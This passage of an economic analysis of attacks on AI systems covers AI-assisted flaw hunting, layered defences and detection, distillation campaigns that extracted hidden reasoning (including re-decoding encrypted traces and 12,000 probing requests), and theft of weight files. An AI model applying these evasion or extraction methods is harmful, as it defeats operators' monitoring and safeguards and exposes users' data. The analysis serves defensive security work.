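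A company's reward is only a rough guide to what a criminal could earn. Spread over 1,000 users, the $90 cost of a serious flaw is 9 cents each, slightly less than the 10 to 18 cents that criminals once paid for a hacked computer. But the $270 cost of running the model leaves out the researchers' time. If checking each of the 54 reports took half an hour at $50 an hour, it would add $1,350, five times the cost of running the model, and raise the cost of a serious flaw to $540, or 54 cents per user.

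The model in this test could not build working exploits to confirm its own findings, but that is a weak basis for predictions about newer models. At Pwn2Own in 2026, some teams told Trend Micro that they used generative AI mainly to develop exploits, and many used coding agents to look for flaws. All the teams that looked for flaws this way reported many false alarms. The Trend Micro researcher who described the interviews thought the main advantage was speed, because an agent reads large amounts of code much faster than a person. None of this gives a cost per flaw, but it shows that AI was helping people search for flaws in AI software.

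The number of contest entries also suggests that searching for exploits has become cheaper. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reported that submissions rose by 450%, attributed the rise to AI, and said the organisers turned away researchers with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Some of the increase may be due to the contest having more AI targets than the year before, and a submission doesn't prove that an exploit works.

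Language models may also move some of the cost from identification to exploitation. Stealing passwords from many websites used to require a program that could handle every kind of web server, or a person to adapt the attack to each one. Carlini and colleagues set up five servers with different software and gave a model control of each, as if an attacker had already broken in. Given the same instructions each time, the model altered the login code on all five to record passwords, and restarted four of them. An attacker with such a tool spends less on development up front and more on each victim. In another test, a model operated a bank's website to make a transfer, at a cost of about $3. That is too much to spend on most victims of a mass attack, but very little to spend on a victim with money in the account.

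### How extra defences raise the cost

Cheap searching and cheap attempts threaten a target less if an attacker has to get through several defences. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out how much less. Suppose a target has k defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability p. If the defences fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability p^k. (Lohn writes n for the number of defences, but n already stands for replications here.) The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

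L = 1 − (1 − p^k)^N.

When L is small, this is roughly N · p^k. With p at 10% and three defences, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one breach. With six defences, the same 1,000 attempts have a 0.1% chance, and the attacker would need a million attempts to reach 63%. Lohn concludes that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can compensate for exponential growth in the number of attacks.

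The model can also give a rough estimate of F. If each attempt costs a, the attacker spends an average of a/p^k before the first success. At $10 per attempt and with p still at 10%, the first breach costs $10,000 against three defences and $100,000 against four. If AI then cut the price of an attempt to $1, the cost of breaching four defences would fall to $10,000, and a fifth defence would raise it back to $100,000. Lohn notes that extra defences can also slow down work and annoy users.

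In Lohn's second model, attackers work on one defence until they break it, and it then stays broken for them. Breaking k defences that each fail with probability p takes them about k(1 − p)/p attempts, or 285 for 15 defences that each fail 5% of the time. An attacker who didn't learn from failed attempts would need about 33 billion billion. The defender therefore has to detect the attacker before the last defence breaks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of making all 285 unnoticed is less than one in two million. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

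This result assumes that the defender has a chance to notice each attempt. An attacker who downloads the same open-source model server can practise unobserved on a private copy. If the attacker worked out how to break 12 of the 15 defences this way, only 57 of the 285 attempts would take place on the real target, and a single attacker's chance of going unnoticed would rise to about 5%. An operator therefore gains most from defences that outsiders can't copy and study, such as its own monitoring.

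### When attempts and defences are not independent

Lohn's first model treats every attempt as independent. The second lets each attacker's attempts build on one another but still treats separate attackers as independent. Both models overestimate the attackers' chance of success if attackers tend to try the same things, since many identical attempts have no better chance than one. Lohn points out that copies of today's worms and other mass attacks usually all fail or all succeed against a given target because they all do the same thing.

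The contest results suggest that skilled attackers often find the same flaws, though AI could make attempts more varied. Of the 23 awards for AI targets in 2026, nine went to entries that used at least one flaw already known to the maker or found by an earlier contestant. When several attackers depend on the same flaw, fixing it stops all of them. Lohn's model leaves out this benefit, so it probably overstates the danger on this point.

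Assuming that defences fail independently overstates the cost of a first breach. A stolen administrator password may get an attacker past several defences at once, and several filters built on the same language model may all miss the same input. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a weakness that gets past every defence, and each attempt costs $10, the first breach will cost no more than about $100,000 on average, even with a hundred defences. Once a system has a few defences, finding and removing shared weaknesses does more good than adding another.

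A list of defences may not show how many obstacles an attacker faces. One team at Pwn2Own combined five flaws to break LM Studio, and another team did it the next day with one. Flaws in a program are different from layers of defence, but the example shows that an attacker may find a much shorter route than the defender expects. Different products can also share weaknesses. Trend Micro traced the problems in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to similar causes, including powerful developer tools that the agents rely on and users who approve risks they can't judge. The company's researcher also suspects that AI-written code is spreading similar flaws through unrelated projects. A company that installs two different products may therefore get less than two independent defences.

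### Cheaper searches for defenders

The tools that lower an attacker's search costs also lower a defender's, and sometimes the defender gains more. At the prices in the Chrome test, a developer could spend about $1.35 to have a model search their own extension for flaws, while an attacker would have to spend $90 searching other people's extensions to find one serious flaw. The developer also knows the code, so checking the model's reports should take them less time. Lohn adds that AI could help defenders investigate more alerts, which would let them set stricter thresholds and make each defence harder to get past.

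Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Carlini and colleagues reported every flaw they confirmed to the extension's developer, but only one developer replied and fixed the problem. One of the other extensions took instructions from a web address whose registration had expired, so an attacker could have taken control immediately by registering it. These extensions have few users, which once made them unattractive to attackers and also gives their developers little reason to maintain them.

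Makers of widely used AI software are more likely to respond to reports of flaws, but they may receive more than they can handle. Pwn2Own passes the flaws its winners find to the makers, so that they can fix them before the details become public. According to Security Point Break, some of the researchers turned away in 2026 published their findings instead. Publication can save other attackers much of the cost of finding a flaw, while the maker still has to write a fix and users still have to install it.

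## Copying a hosted model by querying it

A company can copy a hosted model by distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. This doesn't require finding a flaw in any software. AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes an attack when somebody does it to another company's model without permission, usually through accounts in false names.

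Most of the copier's costs are variable. Writing the programs that generate questions and store answers is a fixed cost, but a modest one for a company that already trains models. The copier also pays for every *exchange* (one request and the model's answer). The cost of an exchange includes the operator's fee, a share of the account's cost, any charge for a proxy (an intermediary that hides where requests come from), and the work of filtering out useless answers. In the profit formula, n is now the number of exchanges, and v is the small improvement that one more exchange makes to the copy.

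Collecting twice as many answers costs about twice as much, so it fails Herley's test for a scalable attack. Once the copy is finished, however, its owner can sell it to any number of customers without sending the original model another query.

### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

Early researchers tried to recover a model's exact parameters. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked commercial services that returned a precise probability with every prediction. One simple type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability p. Anyone who knows p can reverse the last step:

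ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b.

The attacker chooses the inputs and sees the model's output, so each query gives one linear equation for the unknown weights and constant. A model with 100 inputs has 100 weights and one constant, so recovering them takes 101 suitable queries. The attacks on services run by Amazon and BigML took between 650 and about 4,000 queries per model.

Large language models have billions of parameters and are much harder to recover. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Most of the parameters are in the earlier layers. The queries cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models, and the paper estimated a cost of less than $2,000 for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block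 the attack.

A company that distils a model needs none of these numbers, because it trains a model of its own to answer as the original does. Copiers now send millions of queries, where early researchers sent thousands. They especially want *reasoning traces*, the working a model writes out before its final answer. Operators often hide these traces or show only a summary, partly to prevent copying.

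### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much higher figures and names more companies.

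OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The figures below for this operation come from The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

| Accused company | Accuser | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
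| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Not stated | Over 13 million | As above |
| Alibaba | Anthropic's June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
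| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Moonshot AI, in part | OpenAI | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 |

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second 1.6 million. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have traced more traffic to Alibaba after writing its letter. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

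Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An operator would have this kind of evidence, but outsiders can't check it without the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

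OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible, attributing a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but remaining unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also gave no success rate and did not name the models involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In July, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

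The strongest claims come from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse six companies of making distillation the core of their AI development, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

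Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It claims that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Both came out after the stated period and long after R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 that DeepSeek released later, but the stated period would still be wrong. This suggests that the agencies assembled the list carelessly, though it does not show that DeepSeek copied nothing.

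A different problem with the advisory's list for Moonshot is that it includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can run at home without an account because OpenAI published its weights. The agencies also claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, a failed attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot bought recorded Fable answers from a reseller.

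### What the queries cost

Exchanges vary in length, so any estimate of the copiers' bill depends on assumptions. If answers in the February campaigns averaged 2,000 tokens and the copiers paid $15 per million output tokens, 16 million exchanges would have contained 32 billion output tokens and cost $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange.

The table varies these assumptions. The $50 price is for Fable's output, as reported in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The last column applies an 80% discount, the middle of the range Uren reports for unofficial resellers.

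| Exchanges | Output tokens each | Price per million | Full price | With 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 500 | $15 | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | $15 | $480,000 | $96,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | $50 | $1.6 million | $320,000 |
| 16 million | 10,000 | $15 | $2.4 million | $480,000 |
| 16 million | 10,000 | $50 | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| 151 million | 2,000 | $15 | $4.5 million | $906,000 |
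| 151 million | 10,000 | $15 | $22.7 million | $4.5 million |

These figures exclude input tokens, which operators bill separately. A coding agent sends much of its earlier work back to the model with each request, so its inputs can be far longer than the answers. If each exchange in February also carried 20,000 input tokens at $3 per million, the bill would triple to $1.44 million.

The $480,000 estimate is less than a tenth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, which it released in December 2024. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. But if they mean what DeepSeek paid for the queries, the omission may be small. At 3 cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost $4,500, and even 16 million would have added only 9%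 to the published figure. A larger omission, which DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report, is the cost of the research and experiments that came before V3's official training, since the figure covers only the computing for the official training itself.

Training on the copied answers is cheap too. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, and at the same cost per token, one pass over 32 billion would cost about $12,000. Repeated passes, long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, would raise this. But a copier's largest expense is probably the base model it needs before any copied answers are useful, along with the chips and staff to train it. This may explain why the companies accused in these campaigns already build models, while an ordinary thief would have little use for the answers.

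### What the copied answers are worth

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe the benefit of copying with a simple formula. If a copier buys n tokens of answers, the quality of its model is

g(n) = q_max − k/nᵗ,

where q_max is the best quality that copying can achieve, k measures how inefficiently the copier learns from the tokens, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the gap to q_max closes. If t is 0.5, the copier has to buy four times as many tokens to halve the gap. It should stop when another token would cost more than the extra income from a slightly better model. By this reasoning, the last million exchanges in a campaign of 151 million are worth much less than the first million, unless the copier keeps moving on to new tasks or new models. MiniMax apparently did the latter. Anthropic says it redirected nearly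 half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The value also depends on what other training data would cost. Three cents buys less than four seconds of an expert's time at $30 an hour. No company would pay people to write 16 million worked solutions, so it would more realistically generate answers with its own weaker model and keep the good ones.

It is still unknown how much distillation has contributed to the rival models. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the copiers collected, but this doesn't establish how much any particular Chinese model improved. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. If he is right, distillation is a weaker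 basis for a national AI industry than the later advisory implies. The accused companies could test how much distillation helped by comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied answers and one without, but outsiders don't have the data to do this.

If the exchange counts are right, the copiers must have thought the answers were worth collecting. This is weak evidence that the benefit was large, because a company that expected to gain only $1 million from a better model would still have a good reason to spend $480,000. Not every exchange went directly into training, either. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its software, and that Zhipu used most of its three million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected.

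### How resellers lower the cost

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services called "transfer stations" resell it there by passing customers' requests through accounts elsewhere. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of this market, reports prices 70% to 90% below the official ones. The resellers collect free credits that operators give to new accounts, and some also use stolen payment cards or keys.

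They also share subscriptions. An operator can offer generous limits for a flat monthly fee because most subscribers use only a small part of them. Suppose a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 if bought by the token. If a reseller shares it among enough people to reach the limit, the reseller pays $1.50 per million tokens instead of $15. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese AI companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

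Some of the discount comes from defrauding the customer. Uren reports that some resellers charge for a leading model but send the request to a cheaper one. This hurts a copier more than a casual user, because the copier trains on the wrong model's answers. If half of a reseller's answers came from a cheaper model, an 80% discount would amount to 60% on each genuine answer, before the cost of separating the genuine answers from the rest.

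Resellers also sell records of their customers' requests and the answers, which changes the economics of copying more than the discount does. Students, programmers and hobbyists have already paid for the answers, so the records cost the reseller almost nothing. Selling the same records to ten companies costs little more than selling them to one, so this part of the trade is scalable by Herley's test, even though the original queries were not.

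Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using their own customers' requests to copy Claude. Both companies allegedly forwarded some requests meant for their own models to Claude, showed customers the replies and kept exchanges for training. This gives the copier realistic questions for free, and the customers' fees offset the cost of the answers. The customers apparently didn't know their requests were being forwarded, and those requests contained company documents and working passwords.

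Resale also makes raising prices a weaker defence. In Sen and colleagues' model, the copier pays the same price per token as everybody else. When that price is low, the copy must be nearly as good as the original to win customers, so a small price rise leads the copier to buy more tokens. Above a certain price, further rises lead it to buy fewer, because tokens are expensive and even a mediocre copy can compete on price. A copier that buys from a transfer station may avoid much of the increase while still benefiting from the original's high price.

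### How operators can raise the cost

In the combined profit model, one detection ended the attack everywhere. This is a poor description of distillation, because an operator who detects an account can block it without stopping the copier. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned within hours. When Anthropic blocked a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Detection therefore mostly raises the variable cost:

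cost per exchange = fee + (price of an account)/(exchanges before a ban).

In the February campaigns, each account made about 670 exchanges on average. If a replacement account cost $5, it would add less than a cent per exchange to the 3-cent fee. A stricter identity check that raised the price of an account to $50 would add 7.5 cents. If the operator also blocked each account after 50 exchanges, the account would add $1 per exchange, and 16 million exchanges would cost over $16 million. Identity checks and early detection therefore raise the attacker's costs much more together than either does alone.

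Getting past the checks is possible but takes work. Sellers supply foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, and Uren reports that some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can complete the checks in person. A copier that shares accounts with a reseller's other customers pays only part of the cost. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, which made the copying harder to detect.

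An honest customer passes the identity check once and may then use the account for years, so the check adds very little effort per exchange. It is much harder for some people, such as those who lack accepted documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Rate limits affect heavy users most. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made about 860 exchanges per account per day. A daily limit of 100 would have forced it to use some 30,000 accounts, but a programmer with a busy coding agent could also reach that limit in a morning.

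Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning, which is what copiers most want. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to get it to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. At 3 cents each, these trials would have cost about $360. OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning and sends it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. In the later operation against OpenAI, the operators copied encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and asked a model there to write it out. OpenAI says it has closed one such route for everybody and stopped the campaign by 28 July, four weeks after the first activity. Copiers must now look for another method, but a search costing a few hundred dollars may not be much of a deterrent.

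Hiding reasoning also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine ways of protecting a model's answers and found that removing the reasoning worked best, but only for tasks that depend on reasoning. Most of the other defences gave little protection even against a simple attacker.

### Degraded answers and penalties

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect copying. This is meant to lower v, the value of each answer, without alerting the copier. If an answer is worth 10 cents and costs 3 cents, the company has to remove more than 70% of its value to make buying it unprofitable. If a reseller supplies the same answer for 0.6 cents, that threshold rises to 94%. Copiers who don't notice the changes may also waste time and computing on a bad training run, so they have to test the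 answers, which raises their costs further.

It is doubtful that altered answers can do that much damage. One method, antidistillation sampling, changes how a model picks its words so that its answers are harder to learn from. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this defence can seem effective immediately after distillation and then fail once the copier trains the copy further. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a defence counts as broken depends on how many queries and how much other data the attacker has. Results against a small attacker are therefore weak evidence of how a defence would fare against a company that can afford 100 million queries.

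Protecting one model may also lead copiers to target another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

Secretly changing the answers would hurt honest customers most. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. More than 90% of those receiving worse answers would be honest, and they would not know to complain. Operators face the same difficulty as Herley's criminals, who must pick out a few good targets from a large population. Openly blocking a suspicious account is fairer to its owner, who can appeal, but it also alerts copiers, who can open another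 account.

A large company that copies models has assets and a reputation to lose, so penalties may deter it better than they deter anonymous thieves. If copying is worth $10 million to a company and it has a 20% chance of being penalised, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it. In Sen and colleagues' economic model, a large enough penalty always prevents copying if operators can detect it reliably. But customers can lose out, because without a cheaper rival the original's owner can charge a monopoly price. Enforcement across borders is also difficult. In its June letter, Anthropic argued for penalties and noted that Alibaba is listed on the New York stock market and answers to US regulators. Uren doubts that the US government has enough leverage over Chinese AI companies. He notes that in June the government held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to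 avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Where detection is unreliable, Sen and colleagues suggest that the owner distil its own model and sell the smaller version cheaply. An unauthorised copy would then have to compete with that version, and this prospect may lead the copier to buy fewer answers or none. Customers still get some of the benefit of competition. The owner loses some sales of its expensive model, so the strategy makes sense only if the smaller one is cheap enough to produce and run.

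## Stealing the weight files

Stealing a model's weight files gives the thief the original model without having to query it, whereas a company that distils a model pays for every answer and gets an imitation. Most of the thief's spending comes before the theft succeeds, because a single well-guarded operator holds the files. Once the files are stolen, each additional copy costs only the storage it uses.

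Detection helps the operator only if it comes before the thief has finished copying. If s is the chance that the theft succeeds and V is the total value of the weights to the thief, after the cost of using them, then

expected profit = sV − F.

An attempted theft that costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of success is worthwhile only if the weights are worth more than $50 million to the thief.

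### The cost of running a stolen model

Suppose the stolen model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so the file is one terabyte. It would fit on 16 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving some room for the requests in progress. Rental prices vary by chip, provider and contract length. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. The hourly cost would be $32 at $2 per chip and $80 at $5.

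The rent normally covers electricity, but not the engineers who set up the model and keep it running. Two engineers at $200,000 a year each would add about $46 an hour, nearly doubling the bill to $94. A thief who owned the chips would pay only a few dollars an hour for electricity, but would have to buy the chips first.

The cost of each answer depends on how busy the chips are. If they produce 10,000 tokens a second for many users at once, $94 an hour comes to $2.60 per million tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, it comes to $26. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. RAND saw this cost and the need to know the model's architecture as the only two obstacles to misusing stolen weights, and thought neither would stop a thief for long. That seems right for an intelligence agency with a few important tasks,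 which would hardly notice the difference between $2.60 and $26, but the difference matters a lot more to somebody who wants to sell the answers.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's report draws on interviews with just over 30 experts. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a company needs against attackers in that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes to examine how companies can protect their research methods.

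| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level needed | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
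| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3 | Software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
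| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The budgets cover less than it would cost to start from nothing. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year, which would barely cover salaries, but it can also use infrastructure that the state has already built. For this reason, RAND warns against judging security by the price of an attack. Somebody might estimate that an exploit for taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to develop or buy, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it again. Each use risks exposing the exploit, but if the chance of ruining it is 5%, the expected loss is $25,000, which is small beside a $10 million budget.

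RAND's numbers of independent layers imply that protection has to rise steeply. In Lohn's model, if each layer fails against 10% of attempts and the layers are independent, one attempt in 100 gets through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight. But a thief needs only one way in, and RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It stresses that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server could make F very low, however much the company spends guarding the main copy.

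Employees could also steal the weights. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one is willing is 63% among 1,000 people and 3% among 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted that companies must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

A security level also describes how likely a system is to stop a single operation. RAND says a system at SL4 would be "likely" to stop most OC4 operations. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. If ten independent operations targeted one company and each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40%. RAND says only that a system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

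### Where protection stands

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies have reached roughly SL3. If so, they should be able to stop most criminals, but not a state that makes a serious effort. Outsiders can't easily verify such estimates because companies keep many details of their security secret. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025, it did not claim to be secure against the most capable states.

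Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a task force that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that companies have to plan years ahead. Current chips don't meet its requirements. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the host computer's main processor for part of their memory protection, and chip makers' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks.

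RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It says companies could already build dedicated SL5 facilities for running trained models "using proven technologies". But the facilities would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not for a chatbot with millions of users. They are also still a proposal, and they would protect only the copy of the weights inside them. A thief could try to steal the same weights from the place where the company trained them.

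AI may make attackers stronger. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If AI lets ten people do the work of a hundred, a crime syndicate with an OC3 budget could gain OC4 abilities, and a company at SL3 would be less safe even though its defenses hadn't changed.

### How file size slows a theft

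The weights of a large model take time to steal because the files are so big. One trillion parameters at one byte each are eight trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, copying them takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table shows the copying time at different connection speeds, and how likely a thief is to finish if the chance of detection is 5% each day.

| Outbound speed available to the thief | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of finishing undetected |
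|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 95% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 62% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.9% |

An operator can slow the theft of weight files by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Text answers need very little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes of text, so a group of chips that produces 10,000 tokens per second sends out 40 kilobytes (0.32 megabits) per second. At that rate, copying out one terabyte would take about 290 days. Formatting adds to the traffic, and images, audio and video need far more bandwidth, so a model that produces them needs a looser limit.

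A separate limit on each group is much stronger than one limit on the whole data centre. A data centre with 1,000 groups would send out 320 megabits of text a second in total, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could steal the weights in seven hours.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" with a physical limit on outbound traffic that would still hold if the surrounding software failed. Any transfer above the limit would have to leave on encrypted storage devices. This would make work harder for companies that train one model across several sites, since the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. They concede in the draft that such training may become infeasible. Anthropic's measures of May 2025 included preliminary, less strict outbound limits.

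When RAND consulted experts about these limits on network traffic, some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. For a model that serves only text, the arithmetic supports the first view. But the limits don't stop an employee from carrying out a storage device, and they only slow a theft over the network, which helps little if nobody is watching for intruders. Operators should also leave a wide safety margin, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compressing weights could greatly shorten a theft.

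### What stolen weights are worth, and for how long

The simplest measure of V is what the thief saves on training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But a thief who would never have trained such a model saves nothing, and one who would have trained one can often start from an open model instead. The saving also shrinks over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million to reproduce a year later, even if chips got no cheaper. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds that hardware improves and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors can afford to build the capability themselves.

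A rival also can't learn how to build the next model from stolen weights alone. The weights reveal the current model's architecture and some of the techniques used to build it, but many of the methods are in the company's code and documents and in its employees' heads. A thief might gain more from these, and limits on outbound data hardly protect them, because an important idea can leak in a short conversation.

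Stolen weights are worth more to somebody who wants to do what the operator forbids, because the thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals and no operator sees the requests. This part of V may last longer than the saving on training. A model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears, unless society has found a defence by then.

The file also gives the thief "white-box" access, meaning they can see the calculations inside the model. As with openly released weights, this helps them design inputs that defeat the hosted model's safeguards. The benefit lasts as long as the operator serves that model or a closely related one.

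The most valuable weights may belong to models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Thiergart and colleagues expect more and more of leading models' value to come from research they do inside the company, including research on better AI. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that carries a note saying it was written hastily, gives the example of a model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that had fallen behind could use it to catch up. But running 1,000 copies on 16 chips each would cost $48,000 an hour at the prices above, or about $420 million a year. The weights would therefore be worth much more to a state or company with its own data centres than to a gang.

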